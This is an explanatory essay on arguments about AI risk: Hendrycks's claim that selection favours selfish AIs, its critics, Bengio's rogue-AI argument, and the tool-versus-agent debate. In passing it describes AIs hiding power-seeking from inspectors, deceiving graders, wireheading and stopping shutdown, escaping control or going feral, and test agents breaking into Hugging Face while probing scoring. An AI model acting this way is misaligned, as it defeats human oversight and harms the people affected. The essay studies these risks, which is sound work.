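Both arguments could be true at different times. One forum reader pointed out that humans now have fewer children than they could, but selection hasn't stopped, because people who badly want children still leave more descendants than people who don't. AIs might likewise start with motives that nobody intended, and competition might then select among them.

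### Too strong for most forum readers

Hendrycks posted a summary of the paper on the forums. It attracted little discussion, and the readers who responded at length thought he had claimed too much. One noted that evolution builds psychological habits that can produce behavior with no evolutionary benefit. Humans evolved to care for one another, and some now campaign against factory farming, although cows can't help them in return. An AI that learned to be kind while people were still useful to it might stay kind after they no longer were. This is a more hopeful version of Yudkowsky's point about condoms. Because evolved motives don't track fitness exactly, a species can end up better than selection alone would make it.

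Another reader distinguished evolutionary altruism, which is behavior that reduces one's own chances of spreading, from ordinary altruism, which is behavior that comes from concern for others. A mother who feeds her child is altruistic only in the ordinary sense, because she is also spreading her genes. If people prefer to copy AIs that seem to care about them, real concern for humans could help an AI spread. Hendrycks's argument would then show that AIs will be selfish in the evolutionary sense, but it would give no reason to expect them to be callous. The reader conceded that a callous AI could fake concern, but only if it was patient and understood its situation, and people might weed out callous AIs before they became capable of this.

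This is the best objection anyone raised on the forums, because it shows how much the paper's argument depends on its broad definition of "selfish". Nearly any successful product meets that definition, so it is easy to show that selfish AIs will spread. But the catastrophe requires systems that would harm people to protect their own position, which is a much narrower group.

The same reader thought AIs might inspect one another's code, identify the cooperative ones and form groups that exclude cheats. This idea is more speculative, because nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's motives from its code.

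### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen, who is not part of the safety community, had a more basic complaint, that the paper contained no formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent and asked to see the model behind that estimate, since evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted the model to include two facts. People will reproduce the AIs that please them, as they had just done in preferring GPT-4 to its predecessor, and most employers don't look for ruthless assistants. People can also make their support conditional, as they do with employees, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

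The paper partly answers the first point. People reward systems for appearing useful, and a system that flatters its users or hides bad news may appear more useful than an honest one. But the paper doesn't say how strong this effect is, or what happens when it conflicts with the others.

Hendrycks did cite an equation that could have been the start of a model. The biologist George Price showed that the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is

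Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made during copying, for example when developers retrain a system. If *z* measures how strongly an AI seeks power, Hendrycks's argument works only if the total is positive. The equation doesn't guarantee this, because it also holds if power-seeking systems leave fewer copies.

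A simple model shows how much depends on that sign. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems seek power, and each generation their numbers grow 10 percent faster than those of the other systems. The ratio of power-seeking systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so the two groups are equal after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48, generations. If oversight also removes 10 percent of the power-seeking systems each generation, the ratio is instead multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share slowly declines.

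| Conditions | Relative growth per generation | What happens to the power-seeking type |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 1.10 | Half of all systems after about 48 generations |
| Oversight removes 10% | 0.99 | Share halves about every 69 generations |
| Oversight removes 9% | 1.001 | Half of all systems after about 4,600 generations |
| Oversight removes 10%, but covers only four-fifths of systems | 1.012 | Half of all systems after about 385 generations |
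| Oversight removes 10%, but one in ten of the type can hide from it | 1.10 for those that hide | Half of all systems after about 72 generations |

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in every row, including the one in which the power-seeking systems die out, so we can't tell from them whether AIs will become dangerous. That depends on who decides which systems get copied, and by what standard.

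The table also shows why Hendrycks worries about companies that ignore the rules. Oversight has to remove at least one in eleven power-seeking systems per generation across the whole population. If a fifth of systems escape inspection, and new systems draw on the whole population, power-seeking systems increase again. Systems that hide their power-seeking are a worse problem, because inspection removes the ones it can detect and leaves the hidden ones with less competition.

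Forty-eight generations take about half a century if a generation is the year between major product releases, or seven weeks if systems copy and modify themselves daily. Hendrycks expects very short generations. But nobody has measured the 10 percent advantage, which is only an illustration, and Cowen would say it might well be negative.

### Breeding and wild selection

The most thorough critics of the paper are Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich. Their article appeared in a journal issue on AI safety, and the issue's editor recommended it in a LessWrong post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He described their target as the idea that evolution gives some reason to think alignment is bound to fail. That is not quite Hendrycks's point, since a company could align its own system perfectly and still lose the market to a competitor's.

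In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks shows that natural selection applies to AIs in this minimal sense, then predicts the results of a more specific process, blind selection in the wild. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders have spent centuries choosing which dogs reproduce, often preferring meekness and obedience and killing animals that attacked people, and they ended up with the opposite of a selfish animal. AI systems resemble dogs in this respect because people decided what to build and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

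The comparison with wild animals fails in other ways too. AI companies constantly borrow from each other, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. Mutations are also mostly small and random, but engineers can redesign a system from scratch with some idea of what the change will do. The choice of which systems to keep matters most, though, because even random variation can produce tame animals if a breeder chooses which ones reproduce.

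Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison, writing in his appendix that people's choices are "a function of competition," so that a person who selects an AI to stay competitive is carrying out natural selection. He is right that such choosers aren't free. But they still apply some standard, and competition alone doesn't determine it. Companies competing for nervous customers will select differently from armies competing to destroy each other. Boudry and Friederich accept this implication. They say that if an army breeds AIs for lethality, the AIs are domesticated in their sense and extremely dangerous, and they warn readers not to equate "domesticated" with "safe."

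They also point to industries in which competition and safety improved together. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy despite early predictions that companies would neglect safety. The aviation example is weaker than it looks, since Hendrycks, who also uses it, credits regulators for the 95 percent fall in American commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. A crash is also public and harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that quietly breaks the law for its owner benefits the owner and harms other people.

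Boudry and Friederich have a better answer to Hendrycks's argument that clever AIs will survive by hiding their selfishness from inspectors. They reply that an AI must already be selfish before it has anything to hide, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. It could still explain how selfishness spreads. In the last row of the table, systems that hide their selfishness start at one in a thousand and take over. But that result depends on assuming that such systems exist at the start and that inspectors learn nothing in 72 generations. Boudry and Friederich think no one has given a good reason to expect either a gradual build-up of selfishness or such passive designers.

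They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs go feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Selection could then make the AIs ruthless. They doubt this would last, because an AI much smarter than people would presumably plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That may be true of a single such AI, but many competing AIs would have to agree to stop competing, and their intelligence doesn't guarantee that they would.

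### The dispute among biologists in 2026

Hendrycks's argument reappeared in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and in *Evolutionary Pressures*, from the textbook AI Safety Book. Hendrycks (2024) made the argument more firmly in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. He wrote that advanced AIs "will be selfish," although the premise below that claim was still only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force in their development.

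In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's, but the three are more worried that AI will soon move from the first kind of scenario to the second. Müller said in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control." The three also warned that such systems could become dangerous long before they matched human intelligence, just as a virus can be dangerous without being intelligent. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the paper but thought the danger was further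 off.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that experts disagree about how serious the risk is, and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against irreversible harm. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that the same principle had done great harm by leading people to reject nuclear power and vaccines. He also argued that language models don't really deceive, because a model has nothing to gain and its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. For this he relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that machine learning selects among parameters and training procedures, and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive.

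Drexler's description fits what happens within a training run, but it fits the market less well, because companies withdraw unpopular models and imitate successful ones. Boudry's claim about deception goes too far for a similar reason. If graders reward a false answer because it sounds right, training strengthens whatever produced it, and if customers like the result, the company builds its next model to be similar.

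Readers of Boudry's post asked about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader said the incident had erased the line between domesticated and feral AI. The break-in showed that a developer's control over its agents can fail. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behavior without anyone breeding the agents for survival.

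Boudry nevertheless supports the biologists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out that a regulator would first need a way to measure when a system becomes able to evolve. In the small model, that means measuring how fast each type spreads and how many of the dangerous types inspectors catch.

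### Disempowerment without selfish machines

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues published in January 2025, keeps Hendrycks's emphasis on competition, but its argument applies even if AIs aren't selfish and each does exactly what its owner asks. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that rely less on people will have an advantage, and people will lose the leverage that made institutions meet their needs. Each loss makes further losses more likely, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

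This argument avoids the objection from dogs, because here competition selects among institutions, and perfectly obedient machines could speed the process up. It also weakens Cowen's reassurance, since customers may keep choosing AIs that please them while losing their influence as workers and citizens. The argument still depends on whether voters and governments respond while they still have the power, and the paper doesn't show that they can't.

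Some activists think that even Hendrycks is too optimistic. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that no one can control the selection pressure on AI, a position they call substrate-needs convergence. Machines need different physical conditions from people. Landry and Ellen argue that, whatever the designers intended, the parts and variants that persist will be those that help maintain the conditions machines need, and that over time this will make the world unsuitable for humans. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* argues that evolution is a physical process that isn't confined to a computer's code, so better code can't stop it.

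One forum reader agreed that the pressure was real but saw no reason why it must always prevail. An AI could have an ingrained aversion to pollution, and a society of AIs could protect humans by custom, as some human societies protect cows. The model partly supports this reply, since power-seeking systems decline in the second row of the table even though the pressure toward power-seeking persists. To prove that control is impossible, the activists would have to show that oversight must eventually fall below the rate needed to offset the pressure. They argue that no control system could detect and correct every harmful side effect of a complex machine. But in the table, oversight that misses nine out of ten power-seeking systems in every generation is still enough to make them decline.

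## The welcome given to Hinton and Bengio in spring 2023

In May 2023, two months after Hendrycks's paper appeared, Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Bengio published two essays about losing control of it, and both signed a one-sentence statement on human extinction. Most of the forum readers who commented were delighted. Some also worried about what the two men would say next, and one of them found a gap in Bengio's case for concern.

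### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times reported on 1 May that Hinton had resigned from Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He soon added that he had not left to criticize Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Two days after the Times report, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying of the risks, "I'm not sure there is a solution."

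The news reached LessWrong the same day, in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* (Shai, 2023). One commenter said Hinton was among the very few people who couldn't claim that someone else would have done their work. Others examined his forecasting record. In 2016 he had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. One reader thought he had been mostly right about the software but completely wrong about the profession, which was as overworked as ever.

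Hinton had seen the danger years before 2023. The New Yorker reported that when Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he was doing the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He also said then that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and by 2023 he no longer thought so.

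Another commenter in the *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* thread wanted people in the alignment community to "reach out to Hinton to coordinate messaging," since he had suddenly become the most credible public voice on AI risk. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had contacted him on Twitter almost immediately. The first commenter didn't know whether Hinton had accepted, or had even seen the tweet, and hoped somebody would try harder. Hinton may well have missed it, since he said that week that he was getting a request to talk every two minutes, according to Fortune. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that Hinton sit down for three hours or more with Christiano or another experienced alignment researcher.

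Hinton may not have needed the basic arguments explained to him. In an interview published the day after news broke that he had left Google, he made the argument about instrumental goals himself, using the example of robots that reroute the electricity supply to their own chips.

### What the veterans hoped for and feared

Bengio's first essay appeared on 7 May and proposed "AI scientists," systems that would explain and predict without acting. One LessWrong commenter thought the essay and Hinton's departure together might be "a sea change in the most respected researchers." Another found the essay very encouraging because Bengio seemed to be where "Holden" had been ten years earlier. This was presumably Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had once made a similar proposal. The commenter hoped Bengio would now recognize his errors through the same arguments.

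On 23 May, harfe (2023) copied the second essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, to LessWrong in a post titled *Yoshua Bengio*, because it presented a famous machine learning expert's own arguments. A commenter thought it could serve as an introduction to the subject because it was short, free of jargon and in-group references, and came "from an AI person instead of an AI safety person."

Hinton and Bengio's standing in the field mattered because LeCun was telling people that those who were terrified of advanced AI rarely built AI models. He could hardly say that of Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him. Their standing doesn't make the longtime safety researchers' arguments any sounder, but it does refute the claim that only outsiders believed them.

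The two scientists were less independent of the forums than they looked. Bengio's acknowledgments thank David Krueger, an alignment researcher who was active on LessWrong. One commenter said that Krueger had often talked with Bengio about alignment as a doctoral student and deserved much of the credit for changing his mind. Another commenter remembered asking Bengio about the danger at a conference in Montreal in 2014. Bengio jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said that AI was still very far from such concerns. The acknowledgments also thank Hinton, so the two men weren't independent of each other either.

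The field as a whole probably hadn't changed its mind. One skeptic on LessWrong said that most machine learning researchers still didn't consider the risk serious, even at Bengio's own institute. But in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, 36 percent of respondents had already agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The clearest change in May 2023 was in which researchers would publicly say they were concerned.

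Some veteran safety researchers had reason to expect a softer message from Hinton and Bengio than their own. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic, and that simply saying "We're doomed" wouldn't help. Zeteo reported that Hinton has more recently called a 10 percent chance of human extinction a reasonable estimate. MIRI, by contrast, regards extinction as the default outcome.

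A few people also distrusted latecomers simply for being late. In a discussion about recruiting academic philosophers, one forum member worried that anyone who was only now starting to think about AI might not think very well. They conceded that some might have been worried for years but kept quiet because the subject wasn't respectable.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a statement whose signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped the statement would make the subject respectable and create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know that many others were worried too.

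Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun did not. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, against more than 1,000 for the March letter calling for a six-month pause. Hinton had not signed that letter because he didn't want to criticize companies publicly until he had quit his job. The new statement was easier to sign because it contained no specific demands.

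The center announced the statement on LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction*. One reader asked whether it wasn't "nuts" that such an obvious statement had ever been unsayable, and wondered what other truths people were still avoiding. Another was frustrated that the organizers had stopped publishing new signatures before the announcement. This reader pointed out that an academic worried about AI was unlikely to collaborate with Hinton, but could have used the list to find a sympathetic colleague nearby. The complaint was fair, since the project was meant to create common knowledge. A signatory who gave talks to business leaders and officials nevertheless called the statement the most important on AI risk to date, and almost always showed it on a slide.

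The wording left room for people who didn't agree. One forum reader objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which the reader thought couldn't cause extinction, and complained that the wording fell just short of an admission that AI had a real chance of doing so. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket," and that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction." His signature is good evidence that he thought AI deserved as much effort as pandemics, but poor evidence that he expected AI might kill everyone, and some of the other signatures may be no better as evidence of that belief.

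### Bengio's argument, step by step

A signature doesn't reveal its owner's reasons, but Bengio had published his a week earlier. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument has two hypotheses and three claims:

1. Brains are biological machines, so machines can have human-level intelligence.
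2. A computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because computers have other advantages.
3. People could therefore build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals.
4. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
5. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

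Bengio argues that rejecting the first step requires believing either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what a brain is made of as well as what it computes. The second step relies mostly on the ability to copy AI systems. If a company ran a thousand copies of the translation assistant for one day and pooled what they learned, each copy would gain almost three years' experience overnight. Computers can also use far more power. Bengio estimates that a human brain uses about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips about a million. He concedes that evolution has given brains learning tricks that AI still lacks.

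He supports the third step by pointing out that engineers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The fourth step is nearly true by definition, because "potentially rogue" requires only that the system *could* do great harm. He imagines an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to kill much of the population, because its instructions didn't clearly define harm.

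A LessWrong commenter found this example dated because language models were already fairly good at understanding what people meant. The commenter thought the problem was at least as much whether an AI would care, and that Bengio had discussed wrong specification but neglected wrong generalization. Another reader answered that more detail would have spoiled the essay as an introduction. Bengio made the commenter's point in his later FAQ, writing that an AI that understood what people wanted wouldn't necessarily do it.

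Bengio supports the fifth step by noting that over two decades of safety research suggest alignment is difficult. The same commenter was surprised by this, since very few people had been doing the research. This objection is much like Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky's confidence, but it matters less here because Bengio's argument requires only that alignment might fail, which the commenter accepted.

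### From "could" to "would"

After these five steps, which concern what could happen, Bengio describes several ways someone might actually build such a system, beginning with a person who wants to destroy humanity. Few people want this, and those who do have lacked the means, which a published recipe and cheap hardware would give them. If one person in a million would use the recipe, the chance that at least one person does is about 63 percent when a million people can use it and 0.1 percent when only a thousand can. Bengio makes the same point in the FAQ, where he says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much.

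Others might build a rogue AI by accident. An army might give its cyberwar system more autonomy to make it more effective, and the system might start treating enemy civilians as obstacles. A system might also find a way to control its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal keeps pressing a lever that stimulates its brain until it starves. The animal harms only itself, but an AI that controlled its own reward might do anything to keep it coming, including stopping the people who want to turn it off. The LessWrong commenter was less worried about this, expecting training to give an AI some goal other than the reward itself.

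Bengio adds two more routes. Some researchers want to create humanlike beings, which he thinks would mean giving them a survival instinct. He also argues that competition among developers would favor more autonomous systems, citing Hendrycks's paper on natural selection.

### The missing step

The Center for AI Safety summarized Bengio's essay in its newsletter on the day it released the statement. Commenting on the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Bengio went straight from the existence of a rogue AI to doom. The reader argued that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs too. The rogue AI would have to defeat humanity and those AIs together, and Bengio had shown at most that it could threaten humanity as it was in 2023. The reader had heard this objection more than any other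 from skeptics who accepted that human-level AI was likely.

The commenter suggested several repairs. Alignment might be so hard that nobody has a trustworthy AI to defend them. Destroying the world might take less intelligence than protecting it, say an IQ of 200 rather than 300, so attackers would reach the level they needed first. Or careful people might agree not to build powerful AIs while a reckless group built them anyway. One reply mentioned that Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI had a separate step on whether such systems would actually cause a catastrophe. Another suggested that an AI able to improve itself might overtake everyone before any defenders existed, and that a defender would be at a disadvantage because it also had to be safe.

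The objection is correct about the essay. In defining a potentially rogue AI, Bengio assumes that it could do catastrophic harm and doesn't consider who might resist it. His practical conclusion still holds, because people have good reason to lower the odds of a rogue AI even if they would probably defeat it. But nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from his five steps.

In the FAQ, which he later described as a follow-up to the essay, Bengio made the step explicit. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change. P_A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. P_B is the chance that someone would then give it a catastrophic goal on purpose, and P_C that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defenses would protect us anyway.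 The risk is roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of misuse occurs, if they are independent. Suppose the first three probabilities are all 50 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 4 percent if defenses work nine times out of ten, and about 34 percent if they work one time out of ten. So the step the essay left out can change the answer ninefold. Bengio's wording also makes the chance that defenses work harder to estimate, since "existing defensive measures" could be read as excluding the future AIs the commenter had in mind.

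Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue AI of comparable intelligence, but says that this requires aligned AI, which nobody knows how to build. He is most worried that someone will find a better algorithm, run it on the computing power already available, and get a system far ahead of every other. He says its owners would be holding "something like dynamite." Forum readers had suggested both points, among others, as ways to repair the argument, and either would be enough if it were true. Bengio gives reasons to take both seriously, but he doesn't show that a sudden jump is likely, or that attackers would beat defenders who had equally good AIs.

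His answers also fit some of his disaster scenarios better than others. He expects outlaw developers to have less money and fewer top scientists than legitimate ones, so a lone fanatic with a published recipe would probably face defenders with stronger systems, provided those systems were safe. If a leading laboratory made a breakthrough and lost control of it, no defender would have an equally strong system. The FAQ comes closest to supplying the missing step in the laboratory scenario, whereas the essay had started with the fanatic.

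## Bengio's "AI scientists" and the older debate about tool AI

On 7 May 2023, about two weeks before he explained how a rogue AI might arise, Bengio published *AI Scientists*, which proposed a way to avoid building one. He argued that systems that only explain and predict could be immensely useful without anyone having to solve alignment. The person who copied the essay to LessWrong the next day thought it closely resembled the old proposals for tool AI, which would give people information and leave action to them. Veterans had been arguing about those proposals since 2011, and a separate quarrel arose over whether Bengio should have cited them.

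### Scientists and executives

Bengio's model was an ideal scientist who keeps several theories in mind. Almost any set of observations fits more than one theory, and the rational way to handle this is Bayesian inference. The reasoner gives each theory a probability that reflects how simple it is and how well it explains the data. These probabilities are called the posterior. To answer a question, the reasoner averages the theories' answers, weighted by the posterior:

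P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will recover on a new drug. Under one theory of the disease, which has a posterior probability of 70 percent, the patient has a 90 percent chance of recovery. Under the only other theory, the chance is 20 percent. The answer should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. Nobody can list every theory of a disease, but Bengio thought that large neural networks could approximate the calculation, and that they would converge on the correct answers as they grew and trained for longer. The doctor couldn't infer from this eventual convergence how far off a particular network is today.

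Bengio thought such a system would be safe because its training would reward only accuracy. It would need no goals, so it would have no instrumental goals either. People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The system could suggest an experiment if asked, but gaining knowledge wouldn't be one of its goals. He wrote that it couldn't wash dishes but could help people understand diseases or find materials that capture carbon dioxide.

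This suggested to him that governments should ban powerful autonomous systems that act in the world, which he called "executives," unless someone proved them safe. He took some encouragement from international agreements on nuclear power and human cloning, but wondered whether the current world order could manage such a ban.

One LessWrong reader asked what was supposed to make the system safe. It might be safe because it can't act, or because it has no motive to do harm. The first kind of safety disappears when someone connects the system to the internet, and the second when training produces a goal that nobody intended. Most of the older debate was about the first kind. The second became the main issue in 2025, when Bengio defined a non-agent more carefully.

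### Karnofsky's map program

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he wouldn't recommend it. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

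Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who doesn't like it can change the settings and search again. He argued that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. On his account, the tool isn't programmed to make P large, so nothing in its programming would lead it to trick anyone.

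Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, since nearly all existing software could. He also thought a tool might help so much with alignment that it would make the institute's earlier theories irrelevant. The institute hoped to build an agent with provably good goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from that plan above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

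*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum user's repost of part of Karnofsky's argument, includes his answers to three replies he had already heard. The first reply was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would produce an agent. Karnofsky answered that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to go out and collect data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He accepted that this might happen, but thought anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's theories too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching agents. Bengio's ban on AI executives is a similar remedy.

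### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accepted that a planner that only makes suggestions might be the best design, but denied that it was obviously the best or that it would be easy to make safe. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook (Russell's) has three and a half pages on AI risk that don't mention tool AI. He also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions, since computers reallocate memory and trading programs place orders without asking for approval each time.

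His technical objections began with the search for a plan. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a system planning something harder would have to skip nearly all the possibilities. People can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, yet it took decades to find a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. The plan a tool displays will therefore depend on which plans its search can easily generate, as well as on the quantity P. To find better plans than people can, the tool might also have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

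The next difficulty is explaining the plan. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have no way to check that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers could require plans to be understandable, but the system would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

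In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact. He took AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and suggested that a program calculate AIXI's best policy and print it by a fixed procedure with no goal. Users would ask what effects the policy would have, adjust the program until the predicted effects looked safe, and only then carry out the policy.

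Yudkowsky replied that AIXI models the world as a huge collection of programs that predict its next input, so its plan would be a string of raw motor commands that nobody could read. He added that asking about effects wouldn't help much either, because every action has countless effects and a system that listed them all would never finish. To list only the important ones, it would need information about what people value. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might erase everyone's music, and a system without that information might not mention it.

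Karnofsky answered that programmers regularly build readable displays on top of unreadable calculations. Yudkowsky said Google Maps was far too simple to prove much, and pointed to the blend of 107 algorithms that won Netflix's contest for predicting viewers' ratings. He expected that keeping parts of his own AI understandable might be 30 percent of the trouble of building it.

Yudkowsky was right that reporting a plan brings back part of the alignment problem. If a fixed procedure prints the plan, nothing is trying to influence the reader, but the reader may not understand it. If the system picks whichever explanation works best on the reader, it is an agent that acts through what it writes. Modern chatbots are closer to the second kind, because companies train them partly on whether people like their answers. But an honest tool that omits the fact that its plan would erase music is still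 less dangerous than an agent that has already erased it. Karnofsky's case for testing holds wherever people can spot the mistake before they act.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he came to take the risk more seriously. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the tool-agent distinction was probably one of them. Getting to know the experts changed his mind. His experience undermines an argument from authority but leaves open whether a tool would be safer than an agent.

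### How a tool might become an agent

Forum users described other ways a tool could stop being just a tool. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he did this to his own software all the time. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had made many errors while learning to do this without breaking things, and the results still surprised him.

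*Tools want to become agents* (2014) made a more abstract argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan for using the resources they control, those resources include the tool itself. It may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. A person would still have to agree, but might do so readily after years of profiting from the tool's advice.

Another commenter on Karnofsky's post worried that a predictor that understands the effects of its own answers could make a bank fail by predicting that it would, because depositors would believe the prediction. Others in the forum's discussions of oracles doubted that a predictor would choose answers because they would make themselves come true, since calculating a probability doesn't require searching for the answer most likely to do so. One suggested asking the predictor what would happen if it gave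 no answer. Another replied that this would become less informative as people came to rely on predictors, because the answer might always be that the economy would crash without them.

### Gwern's two arguments

The most direct counterargument that readers of Bengio's essay recommended was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern argued that agents would beat tools in the market and would also be better at thinking, two claims that need different evidence.

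The economic argument starts from the fact that people mostly want results. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are only a substitute. A person who has to approve each step also slows the system down, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says how much. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

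1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the translation assistant gets faster, having the manager check its work limits output more. If the assistant needs 54 minutes for a report and the manager needs 6 to check it, removing the manager would raise output by only 11 percent. If the assistant becomes 100 times faster, the report takes 6.54 minutes, including the manager's 6, and removing the manager would multiply output by about 12.

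Gwern illustrated where this leads with chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer proposed moves and the human picked among them. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the other team's human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The manager's check can still be worth paying for if mistakes are expensive enough. If the fast assistant works alone and one report in 100 contains a serious error, the company does better with the manager only if each error costs it more than the value of about 92 reports (ignoring the manager's salary). But if the error harms someone else rather than the company, the company has little reason to keep the manager unless the law gives it one. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or even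 stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would never go away.

His second argument is that thinking consists partly of actions. A learning system can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. One that learns to choose well will get better results from less data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. It would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range. Gwern also cited AlphaGo, the Go program that reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

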